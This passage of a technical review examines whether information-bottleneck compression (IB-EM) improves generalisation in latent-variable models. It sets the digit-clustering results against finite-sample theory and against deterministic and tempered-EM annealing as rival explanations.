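The ten-cluster results show how badly maximum likelihood can overfit. Going from five clusters to ten improved the training score by 28 nats but worsened the test score by 14. Better optimisation did not help the test score either. Among 50 ordinary EM runs with ten clusters, the best training score was −287.50, 18 nats worse than IB-EM's, but the best test score was −326.10, 7 nats better than IB-EM's.

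The 25-cluster model, stopped at γ*, had the best test score of any simple mixture fitted to this data. It beat the five-cluster model by 3.70 nats per image and the ten-cluster model by 17.51, despite having the most parameters. This is the paper's main evidence that compression can control a model that is much too large for its data.

For this model, γ* was very low, within the plotted range of about 0.01 to 0.06. At γ = 0.06, each nat of information about identity has to improve the fit by about 17 nats. If the images were divided with certainty among 25 equally large clusters, the information would be 3.2 nats and the penalty 54 nats per image, compared with 3.2 nats at γ = 1. The "intermediate" value was therefore much closer to total compression than to maximum likelihood. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the combined evidence from 256 pixels can outweigh the penalty even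 when γ is small.

Isolating the effect of γ would require comparing 25 clusters at γ* with 25 clusters at γ = 1, but Elidan and Friedman give no score for the latter. Their plot ends long before γ = 1. It includes lines for the best and the 80th-percentile EM runs with 25 clusters, and the text describes the model as clearly overfitting, but they give no numbers for either. The printed comparison therefore changes both the number of clusters and the stopping point.

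The sample was also small, at 80 test images. Elidan and Friedman used only one division into training and test images and reported no error bars. The advantage of 3.70 nats over five clusters is at least twice its standard error only if the differences for individual images have a standard deviation of about 16.5 nats or less, and they do not report that standard deviation. The advantage over ten clusters is nearly five times as large and much less likely to be due to chance.

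Stopping early improved the oversized mixture's predictions, but smaller models with a structure better suited to images predicted the test images better without it. At γ = 1, the three-level hierarchy with four states per variable scored −312.98, and the four-level hierarchy with 21 hidden variables scored −303.60. These models have only about 9,300 and 9,500 free parameters.

Compression was probably not the only regulariser in these experiments. With so few images per cluster, pure maximum likelihood would produce many zero probabilities and test scores of minus infinity, yet all the printed scores are finite. Elidan and Friedman say they add a prior in practice, which acts as imaginary training examples, but they do not give its strength for these experiments. The result therefore suggests that compression can help even when a prior is also used, but a stronger prior without compression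 might have worked just as well.

### The 2005 journal version

Two years later, Elidan and Friedman repeated the digit experiments on the larger set of 7,291 training images. They reported scores at γ = 1 only. For the two mixtures that appear in both papers, IB-EM gave these results:

| Training images | Clusters | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | −297.42 | −319.48 | 22.06 |
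| 320 | 10 | −269.54 | −333.29 | 63.75 |
| 7,291 | 5 | −429.95 | −439.91 | 9.96 |
| 7,291 | 10 | −411.44 | −425.33 | 13.89 |

The absolute test scores are not comparable between the two papers. Even with five clusters they differ by 120 nats, which suggests that the images were prepared differently. The ranking of the models is still informative, since ten clusters predicted worse than five with 320 images but better with 7,291. The larger data set had about 81 pixel values for every free parameter of the ten-cluster model, while the smaller one had fewer than four.

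The models also overfitted little on other data sets. One recorded whether each of 20 technology stocks rose, fell or stayed the same on a given day, with 1,213 days for training. Test scores improved as the number of states increased from three to five, and the training score was never more than 0.15 nats above the test score. On measurements of yeast genes, with 4,922 genes for training, the models scored slightly better on the test data than on the training data. In these cases γ = 1 may be close to the best value.

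The journal paper is mainly about optimisation. It presents the path from γ = 0 as a way to reach a better likelihood at γ = 1. IB-EM did well by that measure, though its margins were sometimes tiny. On the four-level digit hierarchy with binary variables, it scored −433.28 on the test set, against −433.30 for the best of 50 exact EM runs.

To limit overfitting, Elidan and Friedman now used a Bayesian score to choose the number of states. They noted that limiting the number of states has much the same effect as stopping at some γ below 1. They moved early stopping to their list of future work, as "an alternative way for improving generalization performance". The IB-EM chapter of Elidan's doctoral thesis (2004), *Learning Hidden Variables in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, ends with the same item.

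Neither text explains the change. Computing time may have been one reason, since a single IB-EM run on the four-level hierarchy took just over 85 hours and ten-fold cross-validation would have added about a month. The smaller gaps between training and test scores also left less to gain.

### Later uses of IB-EM

The Hebrew University's publication page lists 70 citations for Elidan and Friedman's 2005 paper, but few later studies seem to have tested stopping below γ = 1 in graphical models. The 25-cluster result has no well-known replication. Related work has continued on neural networks. *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (2019), for example, studies variational autoencoders with a weight on the divergence term.

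In *Applying the Information Bottleneck to Statistical Relational Learning*, Riguzzi and Di Mauro later used IB-EM to learn the probabilities attached to logical rules, such as the chance that a ruptured fault causes a strong earthquake. The hidden variables represent which outcome each rule produced. Riguzzi and Di Mauro increased γ to 1, where the objective is the same as EM's, so the finished model has no compression penalty.

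IB-EM predicted better than EM in all the artificial tests. In four of these, the training set contained every possible example, weighted by its true probability, so there was no sampling noise to overfit. Any improvement in these four tests must come from finding a better optimum. With the smallest set of rules, the average log-likelihood on 10,000 new examples was −1.49 for IB-EM and −1.85 for EM. On real data about films and citations, IB-EM had a significant advantage over EM in one comparison out of three.

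These experiments show that following the path from γ = 0 can improve held-out scores even when the final model is a maximum likelihood solution. We can therefore credit compression for a better score at γ* only after comparing it with the score at γ = 1 on the same path. The γ = 1 score is missing for the 25-cluster model.

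## Why limited data favours an intermediate value

There is a general reason to expect γ* to lie below 1 when data are scarce. Some of the difference that maximum likelihood finds between clusters is due to chance. Pulling the clusters together loses part of the real difference but also removes part of the chance difference. In a small sample, the net effect can be better prediction of held-out data.

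### A worked example with two groups

Suppose we have two groups of ten observations. Each observation has variance 1, and the true group means lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below a common centre. For simplicity, assume we know the centre and each observation's group. The only unknown is then half the difference between the group means, and the natural estimate is half the difference between the sample means. This estimate is right on average, but its variance is 0.05.

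Now multiply the estimate by a factor w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 we have maximum likelihood, and at w = 0 both groups get the same mean. The average squared error in each group's mean is

(1−w)² · 0.09 + w² · 0.05

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from shrinking a real difference of 0.3 (0.3² = 0.09). The second is the variance that remains after shrinking.

| w | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
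|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 0.64 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The intermediate value predicts held-out data better than either extreme. For a Gaussian of variance 1, the expected held-out log-likelihood falls by half the squared error, so shrinking to w = 0.64 gains about 0.009 nats per new observation over maximum likelihood. This gain is small, but an example with 256 independent measurements of this kind would gain 2.3 nats.

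With n observations per group, the variance of the estimate is 1/(2n), and the best factor is

w* = 0.09 / (0.09 + 1/(2n))

The best w is the true squared difference divided by the squared difference we expect to measure. It is below 1 for every finite n because a small step down from w = 1 reduces the variance in proportion to the step, while the squared bias grows only with the square of the step.

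The analyst cannot calculate w* because it depends on the true difference, which is unknown. If the true means were 1 above and below the centre, shrinking by a factor of 0.64 would give an error of 0.15, three times that of maximum likelihood. In this example, some shrinkage always reduces the error, but too much can raise it above that of maximum likelihood.

### The best value moves towards 1 as data grow

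The next table compares maximum likelihood with a factor fixed at 0.64 and with the best factor for each sample size.

| Observations per group | Error at w = 1 | Error at w = 0.64 | Best w | Error at best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0137 | 0.95 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0119 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |

The fixed factor stops helping at about 25 observations per group. After that its bias dominates, and no amount of data brings its error below 0.0117.

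The trade-off parameter γ shrinks estimates in a similar way, but not by this formula. Suppose the group memberships are hidden and we fit a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians of variance 1 to unlimited data from the same two groups. The data have variance 1.09, so by the earlier rule the clusters merge into one below γ = 1/1.09, or about 0.92. Above that value, the cluster means are μ and −μ, where μ is the average of x·tanh(γμx) over the data. At γ = 0.95 the means are ±0.19, and at γ = 1 they are the true ±0.3. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 therefore shrinks the means as much as setting w to about 0.65 would, and lowering it to 0.9 shrinks them to zero, as w = 0 would.

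With groups at −2 and 2, by contrast, even γ = 0.5 moved the means only to ±1.92. The same γ can therefore erase a weak difference and leave a strong one almost unchanged. This is often useful because weak differences are more likely to be due to chance. But the shrinkage depends on how much the clusters overlap, not directly on how many examples support them, so the analyst still has to adjust γ to the sample size.

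The calculation also shows that a fixed γ below 1 gives biased estimates even when the model is exactly right and the data are unlimited. In that case, maximum likelihood recovers the true means, and the divergence between the source and the model is zero. Moving the clusters slightly closer together raises the divergence in proportion to the square of the move but lowers I(T;Y) in proportion to the move itself. For any fixed penalty, a small enough move therefore improves the objective, so the estimated means differ from the true ones.

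With unlimited data, γ = 1 gives the best held-out log-likelihood even if the model is wrong and there are no true parameters to recover, because the training and held-out averages coincide. This assumes that the algorithm finds the global maximum. If an intermediate γ still did better, the advantage would have to come from better optimisation.

### Correcting the information measured on a sample

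The original bottleneck has the same problem in another form, because information measured on a finite sample is too high on average. For example, knowing which of two fair coins was tossed reveals nothing about the outcome. But if each coin is tossed ten times, one will usually land heads more often than the other, and the measured information averages about 0.04 bits.

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, calculated this bias and subtracted it from the objective. In their problem, A is the object to be clustered, B is a quantity observed many times for each object, and T is the cluster. The analyst sorts the values of B into K bins and has N observations in total. If each object belongs to one of C clusters with certainty, the measured I(T;B) is too high by about

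K·C / (2N ln 2) bits

The bias grows with the number of clusters because each cluster has its own histogram of K bins, and the observations are split among them. The measured information never falls as clusters are added, but the corrected information can peak and then decline.

Soft assignments have a smaller bias. Still and Bialek showed that the leading term then lies between two curves of the form

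k · 2^I(T;A) / (2N ln 2) bits

with k = 1 for the lower curve and k = K for the upper one. (The upper curve assumes clusters of equal size.) This leads to an optimal temperature, the weight on compression in their version of the objective. At temperature τ, one more bit about the object adds τ bits to the measured information about B. It also adds k·2^I(T;A)/(2N) bits of bias. The corrected information peaks where the two are equal:

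τ* = k · 2^I(T;A) / (2N)

More data lower the optimal temperature and so favour less compression. The calculation uses no held-out data. But the formula does not give a single value, because k is known only to lie between 1 and K. The practical method is therefore to assign each item to one cluster with certainty and choose the number of clusters with the highest corrected information.

In their first test, Still and Bialek clustered 50 objects using 100 bins. Each object produced values from a Gaussian with mean zero and one of five variances, so there were five true clusters. With 100 observations per object, or one per bin, N is 5,000 and the correction is 0.0144 bits per cluster, so an extra cluster increases the corrected information only if it adds more than that to the measured information. The corrected information peaked at four clusters here, one too few. With at least two observations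 per bin, it peaked at five in all five repeated data sets.

They then tested overlapping clusters, using Gaussians with variance 1 and equally spaced means, with two, five or ten true clusters among 20 objects. The method never found too many clusters, but it found too few when the overlap was large and data were scarce. With 2,000 observations per object, it could find five clusters whose means were only 0.2 apart. It also correctly found a single cluster in data from one Gaussian and in data from a uniform distribution.

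A last test used points scattered around a ring, which have no true number of clusters. Still and Bialek divided the horizontal axis into 50 bins and clustered the bins by the vertical positions of their points. With N points, the best number of clusters grew roughly as N^(2/3) until N reached a few thousand, then levelled off near 25. This limit makes sense because bins at equal distances to the left and right of the centre have the same distribution of vertical positions. The tests support the idea that sample size limits how much detail is worth keeping, although all of them used artificial data with a single measured quantity.

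The correction is less direct evidence about γ*, partly because it estimates how much the clusters truly reveal about B, while the held-out log-likelihood also depends on how well the fitted histograms predict new values. When each bin holds many observations, errors in the histograms lower the held-out log-likelihood by a further amount about equal to the original bias. The number of clusters that gives the best held-out score may therefore be smaller than the corrected information suggests.

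By the same reasoning, which also underlies Akaike's information criterion, the gap between training and test scores should be roughly the number of free parameters divided by the number of training examples. For Elidan and Friedman's mixtures fitted to 320 digits, this gives 36 nats with five clusters and 72 with ten, compared with observed gaps of 22 and 64. The rule is crude for such small samples, but its estimates are about the right size. For the 7,291 digits, it gives only 1.6 and 3.2 nats, compared with observed gaps of 10 and 14. Most of the gap there probably has another cause, such as a difference between the training and test images.

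The formula shows that a best temperature exists, but not that it lies on the more compressed side of maximum likelihood. By Slonim and Weiss's equivalence, maximum likelihood for objects with n observations each corresponds to a temperature of 1/n, which is 0.01 in the test with 100 observations per object. For five equal clusters, the formula puts the optimal temperature anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.05 (γ between 20 and 0.2), a range that includes values on both sides of 0.01.

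Neural networks that estimate mutual information show a similar pattern on finite data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested them on 500-dimensional data generated from ten hidden dimensions. During training, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value, while the estimate on test data rose and then collapsed. The best stopping point depended on the sample size and the complexity of the data, so no fixed number of training rounds would suit every dataset.

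### Bounds for the bottleneck on finite samples

Still and Bialek's correction describes the average error. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, instead proved limits that the error will rarely exceed. Their first theorem concerns a code T with s states, chosen without looking at the sample. Write |B| for the number of values B can take. With m samples, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ:

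|true I(T;B) − measured I(T;B)| ≤ (3s+2) · log m · √log(4/δ) / √(2m) + [(|B|+1)(s+1) − 4] / m

The number of possible signals does not appear, and |B| appears only in the second term, which shrinks quickly as m grows. So we can measure the information in a simple code with far fewer samples than we need to estimate the joint distribution of A and B.

With ten states, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the first term of the bound is 32 × 9.21 × 2.09 / 141.4, or about 4.4 nats. The second adds only 0.01 if B has ten values. But a code with ten states can carry at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, so the bound is uninformative at this sample size. It falls below 2.3 nats only at about 50,000 samples, and is about 0.65 nats with a million.

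Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei read this theorem as the reason to stop at a finite β. A larger β keeps more of the relevant information but needs more states, and the possible error grows with the number of states. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) applies the same idea to the whole information curve and takes the point with the best worst-case guarantee as the optimum.

To see how such an optimum arises, suppose the measured information is always at its maximum of log s nats. With a million samples, the theorem guarantees log s minus about 0.02 × (3s+2) nats of information, which peaks at 16 states. With 10,000 samples, the guarantee is negative for every number of states. This optimum depends on how loose the bound is, so we cannot use it to find where the actual error is smallest.

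Martini and Nemenman (2023), in *Data efficiency, dimensionality reduction, and the generalized symmetric information bottleneck*, calculated typical errors as well as worst cases. For a code that assigns each signal to one state with certainty, the random error is at most about log s/√m. With ten states and 10,000 samples, that is 0.023 nats, nearly 200 times smaller than the bound. The systematic bias is at most half the second term in the theorem, or 0.055 nats if B has 100 values. The bias can therefore be larger than the random error, which supports Still and Bialek's decision to correct for it.

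Martini and Nemenman also found that compressing both variables together makes the bias depend much less on the size of the data. If B has 1,000 values, the limit on the bias is 0.55 nats when only A is compressed to ten states, and 0.006 nats when B is also compressed to ten states.

### What changes when the sample determines the code

The first theorem applies to a code fixed in advance, but in practice the analyst chooses the code to suit the sample. The second theorem of Shamir and colleagues covers this case, because it holds for all codes at once. Its bound depends on how much the assignment probabilities differ between signals, rather than on the number of states. If every signal has the same probabilities, the bound is zero.

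The main quantity in the bound is the square root of the summed squared deviations of the assignment probabilities from their average. For 1,000 signals and a two-state code, with half of the signals favouring each state, this is √250, or 15.8, when assignments are certain. It falls to 12.6 when each signal's probability is split 90 to 10 between the states, and to 3.2 when it is split 60 to 40. Softer assignments therefore tighten the bound even if the number of states stays the same. This is the theory's closest parallel to the penalty in IB-EM, which also acts mainly on how sharply the examples are divided.

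Unlike the first theorem, the second can require a large sample when there are many signals, because its bound grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the number of signals times the number of states. Shamir and colleagues also derived a version whose leading term grows with √(s · I(T;A)), and they offered it as a reason to use I(T;A) as a regulariser. But its constants depend on the probability of the rarest signal. With 1,000 equally common signals, the factor is at least 1,000. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, note that such constants make the bounds unusable for tasks like image classification.

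They proved a different result for predicting a yes-or-no label from a code that is fixed before training. If the code has an entropy of H bits, the training error and the true error differ by less than ε with probability at least 1−δ once the number of samples reaches

(2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

They also showed that some problems need at least 2^((H−1)/ε) samples. At ε = 0.1, reducing the entropy by one bit divides this minimum by about 1,000, which confirms that compression can make learning exponentially easier. But the minimum is often enormous. With 2 bits of entropy, it rises from about 1,000 samples at ε = 0.1 to 2^100 at ε = 0.01. In the hard cases, the code has one very common value and a huge number of rare ones. Its entropy is low, but the learner has to see many of the rare values to predict their labels.

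The guarantee no longer holds when the code is learned from the same data. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) gives a bound for that case, which needs an extra term for how much the encoder depends on the training set. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves that when labels are noisy, even an ideal code must keep some information about the input beyond the label, so a bound based on that information cannot fall to zero. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) instead derives lower limits on the error and the sample size for any given learning algorithm.

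A larger gap separates these theorems from the digit experiments. Like Tishby and colleagues, Shamir and colleagues caution that "IB is not a hidden variable model", because it does not assume that the signal and the relevant variable are independent once T is known. The theorems therefore bound the error in measured information, while a mixture's held-out score depends on how well its decoder fits new examples.

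The two settings also differ in their new data. In document clustering, a larger sample means more words from the same documents, whereas in IB-EM the signal is the instance identity, and every test image has an identity that was not in the training set. The theorems explain why simple codes are easier to measure reliably, but they do not prove that γ* is below 1 for a mixture of digits.

### An exact case: linear regression

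In *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2022) calculated the trade-off exactly, instead of bounding it, for a problem where a learner predicts a number from P inputs. The number is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The true weights are random, with total variance ω², and the learner has N training examples.

Here the bottleneck applies to the fitted model as a whole. The signal is the training set, the relevant variable is the set of true weights, and the code is the set of fitted weights. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab split the information in the fitted weights into a relevant part, which is about the true weights, and a residual part, which is about the noise in this particular training set.

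The best possible algorithm works separately on each direction in the space of inputs and ignores those in which the inputs vary less than a cutoff c. For a direction with variance v above the cutoff, the two parts are, in nats:

relevant = ½ log[(v+λ*) / (c+λ*)]

residual = ½ log(v/c) − relevant

where λ* = (P/N)(σ²/ω²) measures the noise relative to the signal. Lowering the cutoff means compressing less. For v = 1 and λ* = 1, the formulas give:

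| Cutoff c | Relevant information | Residual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 1.96 |
| towards 0 | 0.35 | grows without limit |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.04 nats of information about the true weights but 1.1 nats about the noise. The information about the weights levels off because the training set contains a limited amount of it, whereas a model can record the noise to any precision.

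For a given share of the available relevant information, the residual information peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. When there are fewer examples than inputs, each example adds new information about the weights and its own noise. Examples increasingly repeat one another once they outnumber the inputs, and the algorithm can use this repetition to separate signal from noise. If the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, a second peak can appear at a larger sample size.

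Ngampruetikorn and Schwab compared this ideal with a randomised form of ridge regression. Ordinary ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the randomised form adds Gaussian noise to the resulting weights. With a very small λ, the randomised form came close to the ideal when examples were very scarce or very plentiful, and did worst when N equalled P.

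The penalty λ = λ* minimises the prediction error of ridge regression in large problems and makes the efficiency of the randomised form least sensitive to the added noise. In a direction with variance 1, this penalty multiplies the unpenalised estimate by 1/(1+λ*). When σ² = ω², this factor is 0.5 for N = P, 0.91 for N = 10P and 0.99 for N = 100P. The factor is the same ratio of real variance to total variance as w* in the example with two groups, and a Gaussian prior on the weights would also give it. The best amount of shrinkage again falls towards zero as data accumulate.

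Ordinary ridge regression adds no noise, so its residual information about the training set is infinite at every λ, including the λ* that predicts best. Adding noise to the weights makes that information finite but increases the expected prediction error, so the best predictor here is not the one that carries the least information about its training set. Prediction improves in this problem because the weights are shrunk, and the amount of information they contain does not measure that improvement.

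## The rival explanation: softer assignments and easier optimisation

Lowering γ helps with a small sample by pulling clusters together, but any method that makes the assignments less certain does the same. A rival explanation therefore does not rely on instance identity. Soft assignments may help because each template averages over more examples, or because starting with soft assignments and gradually sharpening them helps the algorithm avoid poor local maxima. Both ideas come from deterministic annealing, which is older than the information bottleneck.

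### Deterministic annealing

Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, starts from the problem of placing cluster centres so that the average squared distance between examples and their centres is small. The usual algorithm assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats. It often gets stuck, because an example affects only the centre nearest to it. Rose makes the assignments probabilistic and minimises

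D − τH

where D is the average squared distance, H is the entropy of the assignments and τ is a temperature. The probability of assigning example x to centre c is then proportional to exp[−(x−c)²/τ]. At a very high temperature, all centres share every example equally and sit together at the overall mean. As the temperature falls they split into groups, and at zero the assignments are certain.

In one test, Rose drew data from six Gaussian groups and ran the usual algorithm from 25 random starting points. Its best squared error was 6.4, which it reached only once, and 80% of the runs ended at 12.5. Annealing reached 5.7. These errors were measured on the data the algorithm was given, so they show that annealing optimised better, but not whether it would fit new data better.

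Ueda and Nakano, in *Deterministic Annealing Variant of the EM Algorithm*, applied the same idea to maximum likelihood. They raise the whole joint probability to a power when computing assignments, start with the power near 0, and increase it to 1, where the algorithm is ordinary EM. Writing the power as γ, the assignments are

Q(t|y) ∝ P(x[y],t)^γ

They demonstrated this on 100 numbers from two Gaussian groups, with 30% of the data centred at −2 and 70% at 2. The weights were known, and the algorithm had to find the means. From two bad starting points, EM put the small cluster at about 2.0 and the large one at about −1.7, roughly swapping the two means. Annealing found −2.02 and 1.88 from both starting points.

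### Hofmann's tempered EM

Ueda and Nakano used soft assignments only while searching for the maximum-likelihood solution. In *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Analysis* (2013, first presented in 1999), Hofmann proposed keeping them in the final model to reduce overfitting. The model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and the hidden variable is the topic behind each occurrence of a word. Every document has its own topic proportions, so with 128 topics and 1,033 documents, the proportions alone add about 131,000 free parameters.

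Tempered EM minimises what physicists call a free energy. Per word occurrence, it is

−γ E[log P(X,T)] − H(T|Y)

Here Y identifies a combination of document and word. The update is the same as Ueda and Nakano's, but Hofmann changes the power in the opposite direction and calls this "inverse" annealing:

1. Run ordinary EM, with the power at 1, and stop it early.
2. Lower the power by a fixed factor and run one round of tempered EM.
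3. Continue at this power while performance on held-out data improves, then lower it again.
4. Stop when lowering the power no longer helps.

Hofmann estimated that this could be 10 to 50 times faster than annealing upwards, and did not find that it gave worse test results.

### Entropy and information as penalties

Dividing the free energy by −γ puts tempered EM in the same form as IB-EM. With λ = (1−γ)/γ, the two methods maximise

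Tempered EM: F + λH(T|Y)

IB-EM: F − λI(T;Y) = F + λH(T|Y) − λH(T)

Both favour uncertain assignments. IB-EM also subtracts λH(T), which is largest when the examples are spread evenly over many clusters.

Suppose a model sorts examples with certainty into two equal clusters, so that I(T;Y) is 1 bit. Softening every assignment to 89% and 11% while keeping the clusters equal halves this information. So does keeping the assignments certain but putting 89% of the examples in one cluster. IB-EM's penalty falls by the same amount in both cases. Tempered EM's extra term, λH(T|Y), increases only in the first case, because in the second every assignment is still certain.

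The updates differ because tempered EM weakens the cluster weights as well as the evidence from the attributes. In the earlier example, the clusters have weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the attributes favour the small cluster by 20 to 1. At γ = 0.5, tempered EM takes the square root of the combined odds of 20/9, which gives 1.49, so the small cluster gets 0.60 of the image, compared with 0.33 under IB-EM.

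| γ | Small cluster's share, tempered EM | Small cluster's share, IB-EM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Tempered EM moves towards an even split over the available states, so its results depend on how many states there are. Replacing the large cluster with two identical states of weight 0.45 does not change the model's predictions. But at γ = 0.5 it lowers the small cluster's share from 0.60 to 0.51 under tempered EM, while the share under IB-EM stays at 0.33.

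Rose had noticed the same weakness in deterministic annealing, where the result after a split depended on how many duplicate centres went to each side. Weighting each distinct centre by its share of the data fixed this. For Gaussian clusters with a fixed variance s², these weighted assignments are exactly those of IB-EM, with γ = 2s²/τ. Rose also proved that a cluster splits when the temperature τ falls to twice its variance in its widest direction, which matches the earlier rule that γ equals the model's cluster variance divided by the variance of the data.

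Rose derived the IB-EM update for this model without mentioning instance identity, which weakens the claim that the method works because it forgets individual examples. But Rose also showed that the weights satisfy the equations of rate-distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression, so the same calculation supports either description.

If the clusters have equal weights and equal shares of the data, the weights cancel and the two updates are identical. The earlier example with groups at −2 and 2 therefore gives the same cluster means under tempered EM and IB-EM at every γ. An experiment can distinguish the two penalties only if the clusters differ in size or some of the states are redundant.

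### Better solutions at γ = 1

At γ = 1, λ is zero and both penalties disappear. If annealing up to this point improves the held-out score, it must have led to a different solution of the ordinary likelihood problem. Several studies of annealing concern only this effect. *Deterministic Approximate EM Algorithm* (2020) reports that tempering consistently found better likelihood maxima than EM for Gaussian mixtures, with the temperature always returning to 1. *BOB* (2023) uses tempering in the same way and chooses the temperature schedule that gives the best value of the untempered objective.

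One maximum can predict held-out data better than another without having a higher training likelihood. In *Annealing Techniques for Unsupervised Statistical Language Learning*, Smith and Eisner trained a model to label words with their parts of speech, using 47,208 untagged sentences and a dictionary of the tags each word can take. They raised the power from 0.0001 to 1 and tested the trained model on 2,000 other sentences. Cross-entropy is the negative log-likelihood per word, so lower is better.

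| Measure | EM | Annealed to γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cross-entropy, bits per word | 9.136 | 9.138 |
| Test cross-entropy, bits per word | 9.321 | 9.325 |
| Correct test tags | 82.08% | 84.00% |
| Uncertainty about each test tag, bits | 0.057 | 0.082 |

Annealing improved the tags but not the likelihood. Smith and Eisner suggested that the early preference for uncertain assignments had carried over to the final solution and made it less prone to overfitting. If so, soft assignments early in training can act as a regulariser by affecting which local maximum the algorithm reaches, even when the final objective has no penalty.

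Smith and Eisner then repeated the comparison on ten separate tenths of the data. Annealing gave a better test likelihood on all ten but a better training likelihood on only five, so on the other five it predicted the test data better without fitting the training data better. This is some of the most direct evidence for the softness view, but it is limited. Tagging accuracy improved on only three of the ten parts, and Smith and Eisner called the results inconclusive. They also added imaginary counts in every run.

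Their second task was to infer the grammatical structure of sentences. On the full data set, annealing (modified in some runs to use a good starting point) reached a higher likelihood than EM in all four comparisons but produced worse structures in three. In the worst case, the combined accuracy score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 49.2 to 34.9. They scored the structures on the training sentences, so this experiment concerns optimisation and task accuracy rather than held-out prediction.

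Elidan and Friedman cite this work as evidence that deterministic annealing does not beat standard EM on graphical models, although its results were more mixed. They suggest that IB-EM may do better because its penalty compresses the identity of individual examples, which generalisation requires. They also point out that annealing needs a temperature schedule, whereas IB-EM sets its steps automatically.

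Elidan and Friedman's own experiments favour the second reason, easier optimisation. IB-EM usually lost its advantage over an average EM run when they raised γ in equal steps, even though the compression term was unchanged. They also tried perturbing the weights of the training examples and gradually removing the perturbation. On the stock-price data, this method performed about as well as IB-EM without any information penalty, but took roughly ten times as long. On the larger data sets, it was either too slow or clearly worse. They left the relation between the entropy and information penalties for future study.

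### Stopping below γ = 1

Hofmann's experiments do keep a penalty in the final model. They measure perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per word. A perplexity of 936 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 936 equally likely words. For MED, a collection of 1,033 medical abstracts, the task was to predict words from other words in the same document. For the LOB data, which consist of adjective-noun pairs, the task was to predict the noun.

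| Data | Word frequencies alone | Latent semantic analysis | Hofmann's model with tempered EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED | 3,073 | 1,647 | 936 |
| LOB | 1,316 | 632 | 547 |

Latent semantic analysis is an older method based on linear algebra. The reductions are large, but they come from changing both the model and the fitting method, so they do not isolate the effect of tempering.

In a further experiment on MED, Hofmann fitted the same kind of model by ordinary EM with early stopping, and found that tempered EM gave clearly lower perplexity across a range of model sizes. The result appears as a plot without error bars. Because early stopping already gave the ordinary EM model some protection against overfitting, this comparison is better evidence than one with fully converged EM would have been.

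Early stopping works because EM learns large differences faster than small ones. The two earlier Gaussian examples show this when ordinary EM runs on unlimited data with the cluster means starting at ±0.05. After four rounds, the means reach ±2.00 for the groups centred at −2 and 2, but only ±0.07 for the overlapping groups centred at −0.3 and 0.3. Stopping there therefore keeps the strong difference and removes most of the weak one, much as lowering γ does. But the result depends heavily on the starting point, unlike a solution at a fixed γ.

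EM can also be slow to find real clusters if they are small. Naim and Gildea (2012), in *Convergence of the EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures with Unbalanced Mixing Coefficients*, fitted two overlapping clusters, one of which held 2.5% of the data. After 100 rounds, EM put the small cluster's mean at −0.5 instead of −5. With clusters of equal size, it needed only 12 rounds. They sped up convergence by raising the power above 1, to 1.2 in some tests, and then returning it to 1. Sharper assignments therefore helped, but again only in reaching the ordinary maximum likelihood solution.

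### Did Hofmann's model overfit?

Brants (2005), in *Test Data Likelihood for PLSA Models*, questioned whether Hofmann's model needed tempering. The model has no topic proportions for a new document, so it cannot directly assign that document a probability. Hofmann estimated the proportions from one part of the document and used them to predict the rest. Brants instead estimated them from the whole document and then scored those same words.

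Brants ran ordinary EM for 300 rounds and tested it on retrieval and segmentation. The retrieval task was to find relevant MED abstracts for 15 queries, and the segmentation task was to find the boundary in each of 500 pairs of joined news articles. The table shows the results when Hofmann's measure determines the stopping point and when EM stops at the best round for the task. Higher scores are better for retrieval and lower scores for segmentation.

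| Task | Topics | Result at Hofmann's stopping point | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, precision where it equals recall | 32 | 49.93% (round 7) | 64.21% (round 298) |
| Retrieval, precision where it equals recall | 128 | 55.99% (round 7) | 57.23% (round 16) |
| Segmentation, error rate | 32 | 5.16% (round 11) | 2.46% (round 58) |
| Segmentation, error rate | 128 | 5.75% (round 9) | 2.07% (round 49) |

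Brants found no overfitting on either task, except that retrieval performance with 128 topics declined slightly after about 20 rounds, and concluded that tempering was unnecessary for these tasks. Hofmann's measure had stopped EM too early, which could explain why continuing with tempered EM appeared to help. Brants acknowledged that tempering might still help escape poor local maxima.

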